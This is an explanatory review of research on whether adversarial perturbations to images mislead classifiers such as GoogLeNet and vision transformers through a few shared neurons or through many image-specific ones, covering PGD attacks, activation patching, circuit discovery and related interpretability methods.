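# Whether adversarial images act through local components or one universal circuit in image classifiers

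## What is an adversarial image, and what is being asked about it?

An adversarial image is a picture to which someone has made small, deliberate changes so that an image classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original object. These changes are called the perturbation and are usually too faint to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could change a network's answer almost at will by making imperceptible, carefully computed changes to a test image.

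Rathi and Yu's *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?* gives a typical case. GoogLeNet, a 22-layer object-recognition network, labelled a photograph "sombrero" with 90.69% confidence. After Rathi and Yu added faint noise, the picture still looked like a hat to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "magnetic compass" with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

Researchers have known how to make adversarial images for more than a decade, but they understand much less about how the altered pixels lead to the wrong label inside the network. The error might involve a handful of neurons or thousands, and those neurons might be the same for every image or different each time.

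### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. The network processes this list in a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every label the network can give. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, so an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 logits. The classifier picks the label with the largest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and "90.69% confidence" is one such probability.

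*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes the last layer of a classifier as holding one weight vector w_c for each label c. The logit of label c is the dot product w_c · h, where h is the vector of activations from the layer below. An attack that changes the label from sombrero to compass therefore has to move h until w_compass · h exceeds w_sombrero · h. Earlier layers affect whether the attack succeeds only through their effect on h.

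What counts as a neuron depends on the kind of network. In a convolutional network such as GoogLeNet, a layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image (or the previous layer's output) to measure how strongly a pattern appears at each position. Rathi and Yu count each filter as one neuron, so GoogLeNet's first convolutional layer has 64 neurons. For *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours examining neurons in this same network, also called InceptionV1. They found early neurons that respond to edges and curves, and later ones that respond to floppy ears, wheels or whole dog heads.

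Vision transformers work differently. The design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 vectors. The network adds one more, the class token, and reads the label from it after the last layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between vectors, and a small two-layer network (the MLP, or feed-forward network) processes each vector separately. The ViT-Base model has 12 such layers, with vectors of 768 numbers and 3,072 hidden units in each MLP.

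In vision transformers, researchers have to choose what to count as a neuron. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, use the units inside the MLP, 3,072 per layer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) instead uses one of the 768 positions in the main vector, pooled over all patches, as the closest equivalent to a convolutional filter. A finding that "one neuron" carries an attack therefore means something somewhat different under each definition.

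"Component" here covers neurons, directions, circuits and attention heads. Olah and colleagues treat directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, as the basic unit. The simplest direction is a single neuron. They chose directions partly because some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit is larger than a direction, and is a small connected part of the network that by itself reproduces the network's behaviour on some kind of input.

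### Making an adversarial image

Stevinson and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Let f be the classifier and x the original image. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to get

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars denote a measure of size, and ε is the limit on it. Most work on images uses ℓ∞, the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 4/255, no value changes by more than 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. This limit stands in for the requirement that a person would still name the object correctly, which no formula captures directly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, so that f(x') ≠ f(x). In a targeted attack, f(x') must equal a label the attacker picked beforehand.

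Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used arithmetic to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε·m·n. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 0.007, the value used in the paper against GoogLeNet, the rise is more than a thousand times the average weight size. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the sum because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not single sums, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

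Many tiny pixel changes can all feed into one neuron, so a perturbation that covers nearly the whole image need not have an equally widespread effect inside the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into a single-step attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the field's benchmark attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard one. The untargeted version works as follows.

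1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the network and compute the loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each colour value, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
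4. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by a small step α in that direction.
5. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(x(t), y) ) ].

For a targeted attack, y becomes the chosen wrong label and the plus sign becomes a minus, so each step makes that label more likely. Rathi and Yu used ten steps of α = 0.001. Stevinson and colleagues ran fifty steps of ε/4 and restarted each attack five times.

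Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. The perturbations were far apart, though, nearly at right angles to one another. One photograph therefore has a huge number of adversarial versions, all about equally effective, and two experiments on the same photograph may involve different perturbations if they start PGD from different points.

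### Two questions and four possible answers

Rathi and Yu separate two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an attack on a given image acts through a few components (localised) or many (distributed). The second is whether it acts through the same components when the image changes. Any combination of answers is possible. The table gives a hypothetical example of each combination, using three attacks: sombrero to compass, wooden spoon to ox, and zebra to tiger.

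| | Same components on every image | Different components from image to image |
|---|---|---|
| **Localised** | All three attacks work by driving up one late neuron. Holding that neuron at its normal value restores "sombrero", "wooden spoon" and "zebra". | The compass attack works through a neuron for dials, the tiger attack through one for stripes. Each has a simple repair, and neither repair helps with the other image. |
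| **Distributed** | Every attack shifts the same 2,000 neurons a little. No single neuron matters much, but the list of neurons never changes. | Every attack shifts thousands of neurons a little, and each image has its own list. |

A universal adversarial circuit would have to be both localised and the same everywhere. Finding that a single neuron accounts for the attack on one image isn't evidence of such a circuit, however strong the effect, because it fits the dials-and-stripes case just as well.

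Localisation and sameness are both matters of degree, so the boundaries between the table's categories are not sharp. A neuron might be involved in a third of all attacks, for example. The answer can also depend on whether an experimenter tests individual neurons or directions in activation space. If every attack moved those 2,000 neurons in the same proportions, the shift would be one direction. Testing neurons one by one would show a distributed effect, testing directions would show a single shared component, and both results would be right. A negative result about neurons therefore does not rule out a positive result about directions. Directions can also be easier to interpret. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated directions extracted by a second network as more interpretable than raw neurons in every layer.

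### Universal across what?

A claim that attacks work "the same everywhere" must specify the range it covers. The weakest claim that counts as universality is universality across images, meaning that attacks on a hat, a spoon and a zebra all take effect through one component. If all of these attacks aim at the label "magnetic compass", though, the shared component may just be the network's ordinary compass detector. Universality across target labels is a stronger claim, because it requires the component to stay the same when the attacker switches from "compass" to "ox". Rathi and Yu built their tests around this distinction, attacking one image towards 256 different labels and then 256 images towards one label. Some sharing within a category would be unsurprising, since Wang and colleagues found that the influential neurons in a vision transformer tend to be similar for unattacked images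 of the same category.

A component might also belong to one method of attack. PGD with an ℓ∞ limit spreads tiny changes over the whole picture, whereas other attacks concentrate larger changes in a small area, and a neuron that carries the one sort may be idle during the other. (When Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, they mean that it does about as well as any attack relying on gradients. They make no claim about components.)

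Universality can also mean that similar features and circuits form in separately trained networks, which is how Olah and colleagues use the word. They reported curve detectors in four architectures but called their evidence anecdotal. Neurons have no fixed numbering across networks, so they have to be compared by what they respond to. An attack that fools several networks doesn't establish that they share circuits, because transfer concerns only inputs and outputs, and two networks can make the same mistake through different internal computations. The evidence for transfer is also mixed. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fool another, even one trained on different pictures, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that images made against several public models at once mislead commercial AI systems. But *Targeted perturbations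 reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found only weak transfer between most standard networks, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that vision transformers are as vulnerable as convolutional networks but fail in different ways.

A universal component is easily confused with a universal perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can be made to mislabel most natural images by adding the same pixel pattern to each. That pattern is a universal perturbation. A universal component is a part of the network through which attacks on many images take effect, whatever their pixels look like. One fixed pattern could in principle act through different neurons on different images, and many unrelated patterns could act through the same neuron.

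### What hangs on the answer

If there were a universal component, engineers could watch its activation for signs of an attack, or ablate it (switch it off) and see whether the errors stop. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes a related repair, in which researchers can deactivate circuits in vision transformers to correct a model's behaviour. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), switching off a small set of attention heads in text classifiers raised accuracy under attack while preserving it on ordinary text. An attacker who knew about such a repair could look for a way round it, so it needs testing against attacks recomputed for the altered network.

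The main defence at present is adversarial training, in which engineers train the whole network on attacked images. This takes a lot of computation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 30 ImageNet models trained this way. On average they label 46.7% of attacked images correctly and 73.1% of ordinary ones, which is 8.5 percentage points fewer ordinary images than normally trained networks of the same design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four such classifiers, selected for their high robustness. The strongest labels 79.7% of ordinary images correctly and 62.3% of attacked ones, at ε = 4/255. If the vulnerability lay in a few neurons, repairing only those would take far less computation.

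If no such component exists, adversarial images would be harder to explain as well as to defend against. "This neuron caused the error" could still be true of the sombrero image, but it would not explain the error on the zebra image, and researchers would have to start again with each new image.

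## How can one tell which part of a network an attack works through?

An adversarial perturbation changes activations throughout a network, but many of these changes may have nothing to do with the wrong label. To find the ones that do, researchers compare a component's activation on the clean and attacked images, restore its clean activation during the attacked run to see whether the right label comes back, or switch the component off to see whether attacks fail.

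Comparing activations on the original and attacked images takes the least computation, since two runs of the network give the change in every component. But a component can change a great deal without affecting the label if later layers give its output little weight or a change elsewhere cancels it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a related gap between the information that vectors contain and their effect on the output, in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the vectors of patches containing a shape, yet swapping in vectors from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the simple classifier did much worse, but swapping the vectors flipped the answer. Huang and Chang weren't studying attacks,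 but a neuron that an attack changes may likewise have no effect on the label.

Restoring an activation is an intervention, so it can establish a cause. If restoring one neuron's clean value corrects the label, the attack on that image needed the neuron's altered value. The damage may still have begun in an earlier layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a component restored in a late layer carries clean information from all the layers before it. In the extreme case, restoring every activation in the last layer before the logits would undo any attack without showing how the attack reached that layer.

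Ablation removes a component from every run, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many images. If attacks then fail, they relied on something the component did. But ablation also removes the component's other functions and gives the rest of the network values that may never have occurred in training. Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Ablation has an advantage for defence, though, because a defender can switch off a neuron permanently but doesn't have the clean image needed to restore a clean activation.

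### Activation patching, step by step

The restoring experiment is one form of activation patching. Rathi and Yu carry it out on images as follows.

1. **Clean run.** Run the network on the original image and store the activation of every neuron.
2. **Attacked run.** Run the network on the attacked image and record the logits.
3. **Patched run.** Run the network on the attacked image again, but overwrite one neuron's activation with the stored clean one. All later layers then compute as usual from the mixture.
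4. Repeat the patched run for each neuron in turn.

In a convolutional network, experimenters overwrite a filter's output at every position in the image. In a vision transformer, they can replace the vector for a single patch at a single layer, as Huang and Chang did.

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Adversarial images suit patching well because the clean and attacked images differ only by the perturbation. Researchers developed most of these methods on language models, where they have to write a contrasting sentence by hand, and a poor choice can lead them to trace the wrong thing.

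To score each patched run, let LD be the logit of the true label minus the logit of the target. Then

patch effect = (LD_patched − LD_attacked) / (LD_clean − LD_attacked).

Suppose that on the clean image "sombrero" leads "magnetic compass" by 8, so LD_clean = +8. After the attack it trails by 12, and with one neuron restored it trails by 8. The patch effect is

(−8 − (−12)) / (8 − (−12)) = 4/20 = 0.2.

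Patching the neuron restores a fifth of what the attack took away, but the network still labels the image "magnetic compass". On this image, a component would need a patch effect above 0.6 to make "sombrero" the top label again. If a weaker attack had left "sombrero" only 1 behind, an effect of 0.2 would have been enough. The size of the patch effect therefore doesn't by itself show whether the patch corrects the label. The effect can also fall below 0, if the patch makes the error worse, or exceed 1.

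Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures, chiefly because probabilities distort the size of an effect. If "sombrero" and "magnetic compass" were the only two labels, raising the logit difference from −12 to −8 would raise the probability of "sombrero" from 0.0006% to 0.03%, which looks negligible. Raising the logit difference by the same four points from −2 to +2 would raise the probability from 12% to 88%. Counting only corrected labels is even worse, because it attributes the whole correction to whichever component happens to change the label.

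The logit difference can also mislead, especially with adversarial images. A successful targeted attack gives the target a very high logit, so almost any disruption of the network will lower it. The four points in the example could come from "sombrero" gaining four or from "magnetic compass" losing four, and in the second case the patch may only have damaged the network. Checking the two logits separately shows which one changed.

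### Parallel routes

An experimenter can also patch in reverse, inserting one neuron's activation from the attacked run into the clean run to see whether that alone produces the error. The two directions often give different results.

Suppose an attack alters neurons A and B, and either alteration is enough to make the network answer "magnetic compass". Restoring only A to its clean value changes little because B still produces the error, and the same is true the other way around. An experimenter who restores one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Inserting each attacked activation separately into a run on the clean image would show that both do. If the error instead occurs only when both neurons are altered, restoring either one corrects the label, but inserting either attacked activation alone into the clean run has no effect.

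*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this. Restoring clean activations cannot recover the full set of components when the right answer requires all of them to be intact, and inserting corrupted activations cannot recover the full set when any one component would be enough. Rathi and Yu only restore clean activations, so a low patch effect for every neuron would be equally consistent with an attack that takes several parallel routes and one that spreads thinly over thousands of neurons.

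Redundancy can also make ablation understate a component's importance. In some language models, when researchers disable an important attention head, other heads that were previously inactive partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backup heads restore about 70% of the lost effect. By that estimate, ablation still detects the original head but makes it look less than a third as important as it is.

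### Automatic circuit discovery

Patching neurons one by one can't show how they work together. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which searches for a whole circuit by removing the rest of the network.

1. Draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges.
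2. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with the value from a contrasting input.
4. If this changes the network's output by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. It keeps the replaced value in all later tests.
5. Continue until every connection has had its turn. What remains is the circuit.

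Conmy and colleagues measured the change in output with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They tried ACDC on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

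Rathi and Yu's version of the algorithm removes neurons instead of connections. It patches clean activations into the attacked run, which is the reverse of the original, and drops a neuron if its patch effect is below 0.1. It therefore finds the neurons that help undo an attack when their clean activations are restored, while the original finds the part of a network that must stay undisturbed for the network to behave normally. Both results are called circuits, but they could easily differ on the same image.

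The size of the circuit depends on the threshold τ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), moving one step up or down a list of thresholds changed the size of circuits in language models by a factor of two or three. A finding that an attack runs through three neurons therefore partly reflects the choice of τ.

The circuit one finds also depends on the metric. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The circuits averaged about 5 neurons when they only had to preserve half the winning label's lead over the runner-up, about 13 when they had to keep the winning label's logit within 2 points of the full network's, and about 26 when they had to keep every logit within 4 points. The choice of metric doesn't always matter this much. *Weight Patching* (2026)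 compared two metrics on a language model and found that they picked out nearly the same heads and neurons. But Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that changing the metric or the contrasting input can lead to quite different conclusions.

Testing a circuit with a different unit from the one used to select it can also mislead. A researcher who selects connections may test the circuit by keeping only those connections, or by keeping all the outputs of the selected components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second, looser test could raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

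When two connections do the same job, the one ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests them. Removing the first has no effect, so the algorithm discards it, and the second then becomes indispensable. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six parts whose combined output always equals x₂. One part copies x₂. Two others hold x₁ and "x₁ differs from x₂", and combining those two also gives x₂. The single part and the pair are each a complete circuit for the network's behaviour, yet they share no parts. An experimenter who found the single part on one image and the pair on another might report two mechanisms, even though the whole network does the same thing on both.

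Recent work on language models suggests that this happens in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words differed, and some connections appeared only for one group of words. But the circuits weren't specialised, because those connections, when added to the part that all the circuits shared, helped on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own. By contrast, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices of method for GPT-2 Small, all taken from published software, and got circuits that differed in behaviour as well as structure. One of the two most common results placed the behaviour in early layers, and the other placed the same behaviour in late layers.

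These results are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the words while Mahale varied the method. They suggest that studies of adversarial images should hold the method fixed while changing the image, and test whether a circuit found on one image works on another before calling two circuits different mechanisms.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

ACDC checks a circuit on a finite set of inputs, but an attacker can choose any perturbation within the size limit. A circuit that matches the network on a photograph might therefore stop matching it on an attacked version of that photograph. Hadad and colleagues tried to rule this out with a neural-network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs for every input in a given range.

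One method feeds the same image into the full network and into a copy with everything outside the candidate circuit set to zero. A verifier then checks whether any perturbation of the image up to size ε can make the two outputs differ by more than a fixed amount. The search removes a component from the circuit only if the outputs are still guaranteed to stay within that amount.

The researchers tried this on a small ResNet, a type of convolutional network, with 72 filters and ten possible labels. They built each circuit from three images of one class and required the circuit's logit for the true label to stay within 2 points of the full network's. Circuits found the usual way, by checking only the three images, averaged 16.5 filters, and only 46.5% of them stayed faithful for every perturbation up to ε = 0.015. The circuits with guarantees averaged 19.2 filters, and all of them stayed faithful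 over that range.

For one picture of a bird, both methods kept the same three filters in the first layer, and the provable method kept a fourth. Much of the perturbation lay below the bird, where the three shared filters gave negative or weak responses and the fourth responded strongly. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the extra filter may help keep the circuit faithful under the perturbation, but they present this as an illustration. Their search also doesn't rule out another faithful circuit that lacks that filter.

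Larger perturbations require larger circuits. In the digit network, the provable circuits grew from 14.5 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 28.8 at ε = 0.05, which is most of the network. A circuit that explains a network's response to an ordinary image can therefore leave out parts that matter when the image is perturbed. This doesn't show that the extra parts form an adversarial circuit, because the guarantee concerns how closely the circuit follows the full network, whether or not the network gives the right label. Each circuit also covers only three images.

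The method is also slow. Each provable circuit for the ResNet took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for the usual kind, and current verifiers can't handle the largest networks.

### Tests for a universal adversarial circuit

If attacks on many images seem to work through the same few neurons, several further tests would show whether those neurons form a universal adversarial circuit.

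The neurons should also affect attacks on images that weren't used to find them. If the experimenter picked them using attacks on hats and spoons, restoring or ablating them should also stop attacks on zebras and attacks aimed at new target labels. This test is demanding even for ordinary circuits. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), replacing a few example images with equally good ones can change the circuit that a method finds. The paper's method repeats the search on many random subsets of the images and keeps only the components that come up consistently. For the label "African crocodile", it kept a neuron that responds to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. Across ResNets and a vision transformer, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, with up to 41% fewer neurons. The method's guarantee covers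 changes to the set of images, whereas the one from Hadad and colleagues covers changes to the pixels.

The neurons that different attacks work through should also overlap more than they would by chance. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) uses to compare circuits. The index is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two attacks each involve 100 neurons out of 5,000, they would share about 2 by chance, which gives an index of about 0.01.

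For circuits to count as one universal circuit, their overlap must be high as well as above chance. Mahale's circuits overlapped about 45 times as much as random ones would, yet the median pair shared only 4% of its connections.

How much two circuits can overlap depends on how repeatable the method for finding them is. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, two circuits for words of the same frequency had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and two for words of different frequency averaged 0.366. The second figure should be judged against the first, which it nearly matches. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer search method gives more stable circuits than a standard one when researchers draw fresh examples of the same task. With adversarial images, an experimenter could attack one photograph twice from different random starting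 points and use the overlap between the two resulting circuits as a baseline for comparing the circuits for a hat and a zebra.

The suspected neurons should have a stronger effect than random ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size, and each one did better than all 100. For image classifiers, the random neurons should come from the same layers as the suspected ones. Otherwise, a suspected neuron in a late layer could have a stronger effect just because of its position.

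Switching the neurons off should do little harm to accuracy on clean images. Otherwise, the attacks may be failing only because the network no longer classifies images well. For example, an attack aimed at "magnetic compass" will always fail against a classifier that labels every image "toaster". Accuracy on attacked images is therefore more informative than the attack's failure rate, and a study should report it with accuracy on clean images before and after switching the neurons off.

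A search that finds no shared circuit counts for little if the method couldn't have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their method after finding no real difference between circuits. They trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and confirmed that their tests could tell the two apart. Testing a search for a universal adversarial circuit would instead require a network in which attacks are known to share a component.

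The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, in which the experimenter ablates a neuron and then runs PGD again on the altered network. Reusing the old attacked images isn't enough, because PGD fits its perturbations to the gradient of a particular network, and some will stop working just because they were made for the original one. If the new attacks succeed as often as the old ones did at the same ε, the neuron was only one of several routes the attack could use. If they succeed less often, or only at a larger ε, while accuracy on clean images holds up, the attacks depended on the neuron in a way that an attacker can't easily get round.

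## Do attacked images use machinery of their own or the network's ordinary detectors?

Studies that trace activations mostly find that adversarial images act through the detectors a network uses for normal images. An attack might make the network mistake a hat for a compass, for example, by weakening the response of its hat detectors and strengthening that of its compass detectors. The alternative is that attacks activate neurons that play no part in ordinary classification, which would be something like separate machinery for adversarial images. Several studies do find that attacked images produce activation patterns that normal images rarely produce.

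### Object detectors under attack

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "bedroom". They began with network dissection, a method for working out what each neuron responds to. They marked the regions of each image where a neuron's activation was in its top 1%, and a second network marked where objects, parts, materials and colours appeared. The match between a neuron u and a concept c is the intersection over union:

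IoU(u, c) = (area where u is highly active and c is present) / (area where u is highly active or c is present).

Each neuron is named after the concept it matches best. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, even though the training labels named only scenes. The matches are loose, and one aeroplane detector had an IoU of only 9%. Its peak activation alone could still separate aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

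Bau and colleagues then switched off neurons to see which ones the network needed to recognize each scene. For "ski resort", the four most important neurons in that layer respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell by less than a percentage point. When they kept only those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The network also relied on a few neurons to recognize other scenes.

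The researchers tested how these neurons respond to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label rather than working within a fixed ε. They altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network labelled it "bedroom". The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less to the attacked image, and neurons for beds, heads and sofas responded in places where the picture shows none. Across 1,000 images attacked towards various wrong labels, the neurons whose responses changed most were those most important to the true scene and to the target.

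These results suggest that attacks act through a small number of ordinary detectors, which depend on the two labels involved. An attack from "ski resort" to "bedroom" changes the activations of snow and bed neurons, which would matter little in an attack from "airfield" to "kitchen". But the evidence about attacks comes only from comparing activations, since the ablations used ordinary photographs. The choice of layer also matters, because the last convolutional layer is close to the output, and any attack that ends in "bedroom" has to produce something there that the remaining layers treat as a bedroom.

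Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, used network dissection to measure how well neurons at several depths of ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, matched recognisable concepts. They attacked images with untargeted PGD and ranked the neurons in each layer by how much the attack changed the region where they were active. In most of their tests, the neurons that changed most matched concepts better than randomly chosen neurons from the same layer did. This link was strongest in the late layers. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the attacks with random noise, so concept detectors may just change more under any disturbance.

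Their individual cases look much like the ski resort example. When an attack turned a table lamp into a "studio couch", late neurons for lamps responded less and late neurons for sofas responded more. An early neuron for the colour orange also weakened. When an attack turned an airliner into "seashore", aeroplane neurons weakened and beach neurons strengthened, but a neuron for blue stayed active. Blue fits both the sky behind an airliner and the sea, so the misclassification did not require changing it.

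Xu and colleagues also divided the perturbation itself into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed one square at a time, and recorded how much the true label's logit recovered and the target's logit fell. Some squares mainly suppressed the true label, some mainly promoted the target, and some did both. The promoting squares moved when the target changed, but attacks on different images with the same true label and target had similar effects.

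In one case, an attack from "flatworm" to "knot" was confined to the part of the picture that most supported "flatworm". It still succeeded, but the perturbation had to be nearly five times as strong at its strongest point. Apparently, weakening the evidence for "flatworm" was not enough, and the attack also needed parts of the picture where it could build up evidence for "knot".

### Neurons that seem to respond only to attacks

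*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence that some neurons are important only under attack. Bluff is an interactive tool that shows how attacks change activations in InceptionV1. It takes each neuron's highest activation anywhere in an image, then scores the neuron by the median of these values over a set of images. It scores neurons separately on normal images of the original class, normal images of the target class, and images of the original class that PGD has successfully made the network classify as the target. The neurons that score highest in a layer count as important for that set. Some are important for the original class, some for the target, some for both, and some only for the attacked images.

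When PGD altered images of giant pandas to make the network label them "armadillo", the attacked images activated a neuron that responds to small, round, brown birds. They also activated later neurons for scales, bumps and mesh, which contribute to the label "armadillo". An attack from "diamondback", a snake, to "vine snake" increased the activation of several neurons that respond to blue, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues interpret the blue neurons as an indirect way to activate later neurons for green leaves and green bumps. The attack also used neurons for general snake-like shapes, which both classes share.

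The number of neurons important only under attack depended on the attack's strength. Among the 30% most activated neurons in each layer, Das and colleagues counted:

| Attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Giant panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

In the snake example, the perturbation limit was 0.1 for the weaker attack and 0.5 for the stronger one, measured by the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes). The neurons that appeared only under attack responded to things like spider legs, blue birds and car bonnets. Das and colleagues use the phrase "death by a thousand cuts" for their conclusion that weak attacks succeed by combining many unrelated features.

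The difference could have other causes. Bluff includes only successful attacks, and a weaker attack succeeds on fewer images, so the two columns may describe different sets of photographs. A stronger attack may also activate the target's own detectors so strongly that unrelated neurons drop out of the top ranks, and so out of the count, even if they are just as active as before.

Even if the counts are right, they don't show that attacked images use separate machinery. "Only under attack" here means that a neuron isn't important for either of the two classes being compared. A neuron that detects car bonnets doesn't normally matter for a picture of a snake, but the network presumably uses it whenever a picture contains a car.

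### Where the paths of attacked and normal images part

High activation is also a poor guide to what determines the label. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog that also contains a ball. The most active neuron they found was a ball detector, which does little to help a network recognise a sheepdog. They therefore looked for the datapath of an image, meaning the smallest set of neurons, with the connections between them, that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a later study with the same title, write this as choosing the set of neurons F that minimises

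(p(x) − p(x; F))² + λ|F|.

Here p(x) is the full network's prediction for image x, p(x; F) is the prediction when only the neurons in F contribute, and |F| is the number of neurons in F. A larger λ gives a smaller datapath. Trying every possible set would take too long, so Cao and colleagues gave each neuron a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and trained the gates by gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues used datapaths to find where an attacked image starts to differ from the original inside ResNet-101. They compared 11 panda photographs with attacked versions that the network labelled "guenon", a kind of monkey. Activations on the two sets were almost identical in the early layers, but their similarity dropped sharply at one layer and fell to zero by the end of the network. At the layer of the sharp drop, the neuron with the largest difference responds to a black patch resembling a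 panda's ear. It was active for the normal images but not for the attacked ones, and a neuron for panda faces in the next layer was also inactive for the attacked images. A neuron for monkey faces responded to the top right corner of one attacked photograph, where a dark strip runs between two lighter ones.

Cao and colleagues traced that photograph's errors to earlier neurons. The network missed the ear after one neuron failed to detect a boundary between black and white. It found a monkey's face after another, which responds to animal eyes, reacted to a small eye-like spot that the perturbation had apparently created. In a second image, which showed a cannon but was labelled "racket", the network missed the wheel and mistook streaks on the ground for a racket's net and the gun mount for a racket's throat.

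In both cases, the attack strengthened faint existing resemblances through detectors that also have ordinary uses. The detectors were different for the panda and the cannon. A machine-learning expert who used the tool on these images remarked that different adversarial images may be misclassified for different subtle reasons. But the evidence is thin because it consists of two cases that this expert selected and interpreted.

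Liu and colleagues also tested the attacked panda image on VGG-16, which had not been used to make the attack. VGG-16 labelled it "beagle". A neuron that responds to a beagle's black nose had responded to the panda's black ear. Both networks misclassified the same altered image, but through different mistakes and with different labels.

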